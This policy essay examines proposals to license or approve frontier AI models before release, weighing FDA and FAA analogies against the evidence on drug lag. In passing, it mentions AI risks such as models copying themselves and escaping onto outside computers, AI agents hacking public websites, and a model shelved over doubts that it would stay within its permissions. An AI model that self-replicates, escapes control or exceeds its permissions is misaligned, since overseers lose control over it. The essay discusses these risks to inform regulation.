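# Permissionless Innovation and the Licensing of Frontier AI: The Dispute over FDA- and FAA-Style Approval

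## What licensing means and what was proposed in 2023

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get a government permit before it builds or releases the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, which in the spring of 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for licensing that May, and two of its members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing plan in September. Supporters usually cite as a precedent either the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft design is fit to fly.

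Many opponents of licensing start from a view called permissionless innovation, a phrase that Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, used as the title of a 2014 book. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that the state should step in only when somebody makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which the innovator has to show that an invention is safe before the public may have it. People who agree on every known fact about a technology can still disagree about who has to prove their case and what happens in the meantime. Under permissionless innovation, courts can still award damages after an injury, and regulators can still punish fraud. Thierer also allows some precaution where a threat is grave and immediate, so much of the argument over AI is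 about whether frontier models belong in that exception.

### Registering, licensing, approving, certifying

People on both sides use "licensing" loosely, for rules that would affect a developer very differently. Suppose a company has just finished training a large model. If the law only requires registration, the company files its name and some facts about the model, and can release it the same afternoon. Under a licensing law, the company needs a permit before it may build or release any model the law covers, and the government can withdraw that permit. Officials who grant the permit look at the firm, its procedures and its record, and need not have assessed this particular model.

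Approval regulation applies to the product. Each model would have to pass required tests and get a regulator's consent before it went on sale, however good the firm that made it. Certification also applies to the product, but a regulator or an authorised examiner checks only whether the design meets already published standards, as happens with aircraft.

The distinctions matter because a regulator can make two kinds of error. It can approve a harmful product, or it can refuse or delay a beneficial one. A register neither delays nor stops products, because nobody has to wait for permission. A licence mostly delays newcomers, who must wait when they apply. Requiring approval for each product creates the risk of both errors every time.

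Drug regulation is a strict form of approval that puts the burden of proof on the maker, who runs and pays for the studies. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks the FDA for permission to begin trials in people. Phase 1 typically takes a few dozen volunteers and looks for safe doses. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3, which can take thousands, usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits its results to FDA reviewers, who decide whether they show both safety and efficacy (Congress added the efficacy requirement in 1962). The company cannot market the drug until the agency approves it, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

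### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Three witnesses testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. Hendrix (2023) published a record of the session, *Transcript*, the same day.

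In his opening statement, Altman said cautiously that the government "might consider" a mix of licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements". The two differ substantially, because registration alone would let a developer release a model without waiting for approval.

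Altman became much more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told each witness to name two or three reforms they would make. He first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards focused on dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he called for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. These proposals went well beyond licensing in the strict sense, because requiring each model to pass tests before release is approval regulation, which Altman wanted in addition to a licence for the developer.

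When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him on which models should need a licence, Altman said the easiest approach was a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He added that the threshold would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He would prefer a list of capabilities that bring a model under the licence, though he thought this would be harder to do. Asked for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

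A developer can estimate how many computing operations a training run will use before it starts, but someone has to build and test a model to learn whether it can help design a pathogen. A capability threshold can therefore determine which models need a licence for release, but it is a poor guide to who needs one to begin development. Altman had asked for a licence covering both stages, and nobody at the hearing raised this problem.

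Altman did not want licensing to slow down small companies and open-source projects (those that publish their models for anyone to use and change), and he wanted the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Accounts of the hearing sometimes describe this as an exemption, but he also told the senators that smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules, since a smaller model can do great harm too. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023. Altman was the licence's most prominent advocate that year, but he later changed his position.

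Marcus endorsed the FDA comparison more openly. He first proposed a safety review like the FDA's before a company releases a product to something like a hundred million people, and then an agency that monitors products after release and can recall them. As he explained it to Hirono, the developer would submit a safety case, a written argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and would receive a licence only if outside scientists were satisfied with it. He did not object to research, or to deployment to a million or even ten million people, where problems might show up early. His scheme therefore looks more like the phases of a drug trial, which involve progressively more people, than a single approval required before any release.

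Marcus's main example was AutoGPT, free software that let a language model write code and act on the internet by itself. He thought an outside agency should have had some assurance about cybersecurity first. The example is awkward for him because outsiders wrote AutoGPT within weeks of OpenAI opening its chatbot to plug-ins, and a reviewer examining only OpenAI's own product would have had to foresee what other people would build on it.

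Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, preferred nuclear power as the model. He said nobody can simply decide to build a reactor, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants, and he wanted an agency for AI that issues a licence "and can take it away". Altman agreed. The nuclear analogy is stricter than the drug one in at least one respect. A utility needs the commission's permission before it builds, while a drug company can synthesise a new compound and does not need the FDA's consent until it wants to test the compound on people.

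Montgomery argued instead for what IBM calls precision regulation, in which rules govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The strictest rules would apply where the risk to people is greatest, companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems, and people would always know when they were dealing with an AI. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so, but she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses has little to assess until a user types a request. That objection is strong for general-purpose models but weak for products such as loan-screening software, whose use is known from the start.

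Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, doubted the idea of an agency. He and Marcus both warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Hawley asked why injured people shouldn't just be allowed to sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and Hawley answered that the threat of one is a powerful tool. Lawsuits were the closest remedy to permissionless innovation that the senators discussed, since courts act after a harm and nobody needs permission to launch a product. Hawley's doubts about an agency make the proposal he put his name to four months later a little surprising.

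### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The September 2023 framework outlines a law under five headings, the first of which is licensing. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to supply information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit licence applicants.

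All of these conditions concern the company. It must have a testing programme, but the clause sets no score that a model must reach and does not require the oversight body to decide whether each model is safe. A licensed company could run its tests, dislike the results and release the model anyway. Whether that broke a rule would depend on what a risk-management programme must contain, which the framework leaves open. The licence is more like a restaurant's hygiene licence than a drug approval, because a hygiene inspector checks the kitchen rather than each dish. The FDA comparison fits what Marcus asked for, and the second item on Altman's list, much better than it fits this framework.

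In other respects the senators went further than Altman. They named GPT-4, which was already on the market, while he had spoken of future systems. They also covered some high-risk uses, which were IBM's concern, and under a separate heading they included the right Hawley wanted for private citizens to sue over harms from AI.

### The 2025 bill

Two years later the same senators introduced a bill, which does not require a licence. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting those duties, and the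 fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Section 4 of the bill makes deployment depend only on the developer's taking part in testing and supplying materials. Government testers would assess how likely the system is to cause incidents such as loss of control, give the developer a formal report and recommend precautions. Contrary to some press accounts, a model would not need to meet safety criteria before release, because the bill sets no pass mark and gives the government no power to refuse. A company that cooperated fully could release a model without penalty even if it did very badly in testing.

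However, the bill does not define "participate" and sets no time limit on the testing. If the department treated participation as incomplete until its testers had finished, it could hold a model back for months without rejecting it. Officials could then wrongly delay a release, but they still could not block one, even if their own test results counted against it.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on a trade blog, similarly argues that the department gets no regulatory oversight powers, but that the duty to supply information, backed by a heavy penalty, amounts to regulation in practice and would surely grow. The bill's text gives some support to that prediction, since it would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommended certification procedures and licensing requirements. The senators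 had therefore put off licensing until there was test data to argue from.

They chose the threshold Altman liked less and made it hard to change. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Open-source developers above the threshold would not get lighter requirements, because publishing a model openly counts as deploying it.

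The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. By then the bill had gained one more sponsor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a committee member, as Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted in March. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in mid-September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections. Senators' talks on a different bipartisan safety bill stalled two weeks later, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett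 and Gold, 2026). S. 2938 will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The laws that passed instead came from the states and rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish those practices and report serious incidents. It also gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims, an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is named after. New York's RAISE Act followed late the same year, and Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The Illinois act is the first to require outside safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), though not until 2028. It targets developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate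 risks*), which spares the small firms Altman had worried about. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three statutes are similar enough to form a national standard in practice (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). None of the three requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. Penalties come only after a violation and are modest. The Illinois maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), whereas S. 2938 would charge at least $1 million a day.

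## The case for permissionless innovation and the cost of delay

Medicine provides the best evidence defenders of permissionless innovation have that waiting for approval leads to deaths. Economists were debating the question there fifty years before Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing.

### Blame and the invisible graveyard

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, gave the argument its best-known image, the "invisible graveyard". In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), he uses it to describe patients who die because an FDA official held back a drug that could have saved them. Their relatives never learn this, so the official is almost never blamed. But if she approves a drug that hurts people, journalists interview the families, Congress holds hearings and her career suffers. When a drug's effects are uncertain, she will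 therefore demand more evidence than patients would want.

A harmful drug on the market leads to injuries, complaints and lawsuits, and doctors stop prescribing it, but nothing signals the mistake when a good drug never becomes available. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on the website that Tabarrok wrote with the economist Daniel Klein, suggests that wrongly delaying a drug may be the worse error, because nothing corrects it.

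Klein and Tabarrok rely mainly on the account of Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The episode is good evidence that fear of blame gives regulators a motive to delay, but it is poor evidence of the harm delay causes, since the FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application.

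The AIDS crisis fits the theory better. Patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, more than a thousand people protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and officials for once took some blame for withholding treatment. Tabarrok thought the public had also begun to notice deaths from regulatory delay during the Covid pandemic. In Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), he recalled announcing that 14,696 Americans had died of Covid since Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its vaccine. That number isn't an estimate of how many deaths the review caused, because most of those people had caught the virus before a first dose could have protected them.

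People waiting for a product turn to alternatives in the meantime. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), drawing on the economist Casey Mulligan, notes that while the FDA held vaccines to a high standard, school districts closed classrooms without having to show that closure was safe or effective.

### What the drug studies found

An agency that leans towards delay can still prevent more deaths than it causes, so the case against delay needs numbers. Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, whose work Tabarrok's FEE essay reports, calculated how strict a drug trial should be to minimise total harm. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, where about 1% of patients diagnosed at stage IV survive five years, they put the best figure at 27.9%, because those patients lose little by trying an ineffective drug. For prostate cancer it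 was 1.2%, which is stricter than current practice. Their result supports varying the standard by disease. Tabarrok goes well beyond it by proposing that the FDA stop banning products and instead publish information, as a consumer magazine does.

The historical evidence starts with Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law that required drug makers to prove their drugs work. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. His model predicted little change, but the actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He found no sign that the missing drugs were mostly worthless, and he estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

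A before-and-after comparison in one country can't separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the 1960s, so in 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain. They found that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. A good part of the American decline therefore had causes other than the law, though the gap between the two countries is still large.

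William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the medicines that doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States. Among drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 and sold in only one of the two countries, Britain had nearly four times as many. His work made "drug lag" a standard term for the later arrival of medicines where approval takes longer. In 1985, Dale Gieringer went beyond availability and tried to measure the effect on health. He estimated that the FDA's extra strictness, compared with other countries, saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives a decade, and that its delays led to the loss of 21,000 to 120,000. Even his lowest estimate of lives lost is about twice his highest estimate of lives saved. The roughly sixfold range for lives lost reflects how much he had to assume about a handful of important drugs.

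Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, are the most cited of these. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and Adam Thierer open *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) with them. They write that the FDA approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and did not approve it for angina and high blood pressure until 1978. Medical histories usually date those later approvals to 1973 and 1976, which shortens the delay but does not eliminate it.

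Their claim that delaying beta-blockers caused thousands of deaths a year has weaker support. A much-repeated version comes from Wardell, who estimated that the drug practolol could save 10,000 Americans a year. Practolol never reached the American market, and in Britain it damaged some patients' eyes and scarred their abdominal lining badly enough that its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The strongest evidence that beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack came only in 1981 and 1982. In a US trial of 3,837 patients, 7.2% of those on propranolol died over about two years, against 9.8% on a placebo. The benefit was large, but regulators in 1972 did not have that evidence.

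Misoprostol, which prevents ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers, is a comparable case. It was available in some countries by 1985, but the FDA didn't approve it until December 1988. Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who campaigned against FDA delay, estimated that the drug would have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives a year, according to a post on Econlib (2017). The total would be that high only if most patients at risk had started the drug promptly.

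The main counter-example is thalidomide, a sedative that harmed about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, whose mothers took it during pregnancy. From 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked the company for better safety data, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. Her delay was very valuable, but she was acting under a 1938 law that required evidence only of safety. The case therefore supports safety review but does little to support the efficacy rule that Peltzman criticized.

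A better test came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access brought gains worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the harm from drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn was 56,000 years. They reached the estimate of gains by converting economic benefits into years of life, not by counting survivors. In the same year Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the margin of error was very wide. FDA staff also disputed how the study had classified some drugs, and Carpenter and his colleagues published corrected figures but stood by their conclusion.

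The two findings are compatible. More staff can speed up review with little loss of safety, while a deadline can push a tired reviewer into a bad decision. Neither study shows what would happen without an approval requirement. Supporters of lighter regulation sometimes point to compounded weight-loss drugs. According to a post on Marginal Revolution, about two million Americans took these drugs from a loosely supervised supply chain, apparently without unusual side effects. But the pharmacies were copying medicines that had already passed FDA trials.

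### From medicines to AI models

Tabarrok's essays on the graveyard concern medicine, and mainly other writers have used his argument against AI licensing. *AI #13*, a 2023 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, lists him among the people less worried that AI will kill everyone, but that is a view about the size of the danger, not about licensing. The magazine Reason applied the argument to AI on the day of Altman's testimony, in *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, predicting that a licence would slow innovation without much reducing risk.

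Thierer and Chilson made the argument more fully three weeks later in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), for the Federalist Society. They argue that an agency is worth creating when it gathers expertise that nobody else has. AI, in their view, is general-purpose computation, and the people who understand its risks in transport or medicine already work for the agencies that oversee those fields. An agency with power over every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy. They add that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them.

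The point about expertise is persuasive against a regulator of all AI uses but weaker against a narrow frontier licence. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a specialised question that a transport regulator is not particularly well placed to answer.

A remark by Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, prompted their 2026 essay. He said the Trump administration might allow advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. The White House soon backed away from the idea. By July its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was ruling out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

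In that essay Thierer and Chilson compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA, because laboratory work and clinical trials account for most of those years, and the agency aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. But even a ten-month review would take up most of the time a model stays current. Thierer and Chilson also argue that delaying a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a treatment, since the model might speed up diagnosis, drug discovery and cyber defence at once. They add that requiring approval for a system that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

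The harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. If a regulator holds back a new AI model, people still have the previous one and lose only the improvement, whereas patients waiting for the first treatment for a fatal disease may have nothing else. Advocates often leave out this distinction. Ginn, in *Washington Should Let America's AI Flourish*, supports his claim that delay is not neutral with a study in which AI-assisted mammography found 20% more cancers. But mammography software is a specialised product, and an approval requirement for frontier models would not cover it.

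Maxwell Tabarrok (not Alex) also criticizes the FDA and would make its efficacy testing non-binding, but his case against AI regulation rests less on delay than on government incentives. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), he accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk. But he argues that officials have little reason to care about a global catastrophe, because most of the damage would fall outside their own country and after the next election, while they have strong reasons to race for military AI. He expects them to slow civilian uses and keep the dangerous ones, as he thinks they did with nuclear technology. He also thinks that even a successful safety campaign could go wrong, since the powerful environmental review law that environmentalists won in 1970 now obstructs solar and wind farms.

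The essay prompted a long argument on the forum LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that advocates of regulation know it often misfires, but want to try it because they expect things to go worse without it. Richard Ngo answered that people who think everything is doomed should be especially careful not to make things worse for those who disagree, in case those people are right. Another commenter asked why anyone would trust companies that care about the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that asset prices reflect the longer term. For example, a retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm. This argument is much weaker for a catastrophe, because a company's shares can't fall below zero, so its owners lose the same amount whether it kills a thousand people or ten million.

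The same limit affects these writers' alternatives to licensing. In 2023 Thierer and Chilson preferred the common law, under which injured people can sue, along with consumer protection, voluntary codes and existing agencies that can order recalls. In 2026 they added voluntary testing, shared technical standards, information sharing and early access for cyber defenders. These measures are a serious alternative for a faulty medical chatbot, because someone can trace the injury and the company can pay damages and change the product quickly. But the threat of a lawsuit deters less when the damages would exceed everything the defendant owns.

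### Harm to people who never chose the risk

In *Regulating AI*, an American Enterprise Institute interview, Bronwyn Howell says that drugs mostly harm the people who take them, and that earlier science usually gives some idea of which dose is dangerous. There are exceptions, such as thalidomide, which harmed the children of women who took it while pregnant, but the number of patients still limits the harm, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug. But someone who uses an AI model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid can hurt millions of people who have never used AI.

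Whether a mistake can be undone depends on how the company releases the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can get them back. Switching a model off also comes too late if the harm happens before anyone notices the danger. Klein and Tabarrok's claim that wrong approvals correct themselves is reasonable for most drugs and many hosted models, but not for released weights.

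This is why a person can accept the whole drug-lag critique and still want AI models to pass a safety check before release. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes both positions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He wants government to be able to block frontier models that fail safety tests, but he also complains that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. He asks the FDA to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and to approve very effective treatments faster. A contributor to LawAI likewise describes himself as a sceptic of AI regulation in general who backs targeted rules on catastrophic risk.

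Carpenter, who co-wrote the study of FDA deadlines, is more hesitant than either. Carpenter (2024) conceded that the libertarian critics of an FDA for AI "may have it right". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) then listed several reasons drug-style approval suits frontier models badly, including the difficulty of defining the product and the possibility that harm spreads from one place to another. Harm that spreads makes a regulator's job harder, but it also makes a mistaken release more damaging.

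A calculation with illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured, shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose a review delays a model by two months, and 5,000 people die each month whom the model would have saved, for a total of 10,000 deaths. Suppose also that the model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and that review would prevent half of such disasters. The expected number of lives saved by review is the chance of disaster, times the share that review prevents, times the number of people the disaster would kill.

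| Deaths in the disaster | Chance of disaster | Expected lives saved by review | Lives lost to delay | Net effect of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 lost |
| 20 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | even |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 saved |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 lost |

The answer depends on how bad the worst case is and how likely it is. Someone who thinks a model could cause at most a few thousand deaths should oppose the review, and better evidence about beta-blockers would not change that. At least for the models of 2026, the assumed death toll from delay is probably too high, which favors the opponents of review. At 5,000 deaths a month, the 18-day delay in June would have caused about 3,000 deaths, even though people could still use older models and competing ones.

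Matthew Barnett used a still more generous figure in the LessWrong exchange. About 0.7% of people die each year, so he reasoned that a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of human extinction by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. That assumes AI would otherwise prevent every death almost at once. Kokotajlo accepted the number and thought that a pause at the right moment would easily exceed it, improving the odds by ten percentage points or more. Barnett put the whole risk at not much above 10% and doubted that a pause would remove most of it. Although they agreed on the method, they disagreed about how dangerous AI is and how the extra year would be used.

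The share of disasters that review would catch is just as uncertain. The critic in AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable while a language model's are not, so nobody could certify a model as safe. If reviewers caught only 5% of disasters, the break-even point in the example would rise from 20 million deaths to 200 million. But if a model's risks are that hard to measure, its developer also can't show that the chance of disaster is below 0.1%.

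## The case for approval or certification before release

Advocates of approval would require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, because developers have the model, the training records and the staff who can run the tests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published two months after Altman's testimony, sets out this argument at length. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim.

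Supporters of approval before release point to three problems. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer doesn't expect, and users may discover them only after release. For example, users found that language models solve harder problems when told to reason step by step. Developers also can't reliably prevent misuse, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards. Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Rules for particular uses, which IBM favored, would miss part of this danger because they would cover regulated users such as hospitals but not criminals who download the weights.

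Anderljung and colleagues wanted government to help develop safety standards, see what developers were doing, and make them comply with the standards. Licensing was the strictest of several ways to enforce compliance. A developer seeking a licence to deploy a model would have to show that it had met the standards, much as a drug company does. A licence to develop a model might require good security for the weights and a risk assessment before training. But they thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive.

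### The proposals of 2026

Amodei thinks the danger has now arrived. He and Anthropic previously backed disclosure laws, partly because nobody knew which tests would matter. He warns that under a rigid list of requirements, a company can spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. He changed his position mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he argues could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

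Under the legislative proposal that Anthropic published with his June essay, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release, but only for these four risks. The law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though the essay doesn't explain how.

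The short list partly addresses Thierer and Chilson's fear of an agency that regulates every use of AI. It also means that a model could pass all four tests and still be dangerous in a way that none of them covers.

OpenAI's 2026 proposal differs on the main point, because its outside evaluator could not block deployment. As with the testing in S. 2938, a bad result would inform the government but would not stop the company from releasing the model. The company might still choose to hold the model back to protect its reputation.

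Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called in October for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026). Critics of the FDA would cite the same figure as an argument against his proposal. The report adds that OpenAI had just shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. This suggests that testing before release can find problems worth acting on, but also that a company will sometimes act on them without being forced to.

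### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Amodei prefers the FAA as a model. The agency publishes airworthiness standards, and a manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner agrees with the agency on how to show that the design meets each standard. The manufacturer then does the analyses, ground tests and flight tests. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. A production certificate allows the factory to build copies of that design, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

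The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. Once an aircraft is in service, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to fix a fault, or ground a whole fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body, investigates accidents and can't write rules. It can criticise the FAA's rules, which is easier for an outsider than for the agency that approved the design.

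Some parts of aircraft certification would carry over to AI better than others. A type certificate would correspond to approval of a model. Production certificates would be of little use, since every copy of a model's weights is identical. But customers use models in different settings. One may give the model access to the internet, and another may retrain it on new data. The closest equivalent of an airworthiness certificate would therefore be a check on each important deployment. Orders to fix faults would work only for hosted models.

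Advocates have good reasons to prefer the FAA's model to the FDA's. Under published standards, a developer knows in advance what it must show, and delegation gives the regulator access to expertise it can't hire. The FAA also doesn't judge whether a new airliner is needed. Much of the evidence on drugs lost to regulation, including Peltzman's, concerns the FDA's efficacy requirement, which a safety-only certificate for AI would not include.

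Aviation also has a very good safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Certification is only part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and more reliable engines. Regulators wrote many of the standards after crashes, over about ninety years. Each crash was terrible, but the damage was limited, so the industry survived and could learn from it. Advocates of AI approval can't plan to learn from catastrophes in the same way.

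### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the obvious test of the aviation model because the FAA had certified it before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights, that sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

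By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegation was only part of what went wrong. Boeing first described a weaker version of MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. FAA engineers never got a full account of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

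The safeguards that apply after approval failed too. After the first crash, the FAA ordered that pilots get instructions for handling the fault, but let the MAX keep flying. The agency itself estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each of a manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. Before the agency delegates findings on critical design features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress kept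 delegation, presumably because the FAA couldn't have replaced Boeing's engineers.

The main lesson for AI comes from how the product changed after its first safety analysis, because AI developers update their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

 

### What the comparison with drugs supports

The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise about drug-style approval is that an AI model can change after release. A drug molecule stays the same from the laboratory to the pharmacy, so reviewers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product, or whether the developer or the customer should apply for approval. An unreleased model can also cause harm if someone steals it, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf.

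Their second difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have statistical methods for estimating how common it is. With frontier AI, experts can name some possible disasters but can't say how likely they are, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008 had this weakness, because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. The third difficulty is that harm can cross borders, so approval in one country offers limited protection if developers elsewhere face no similar rule.

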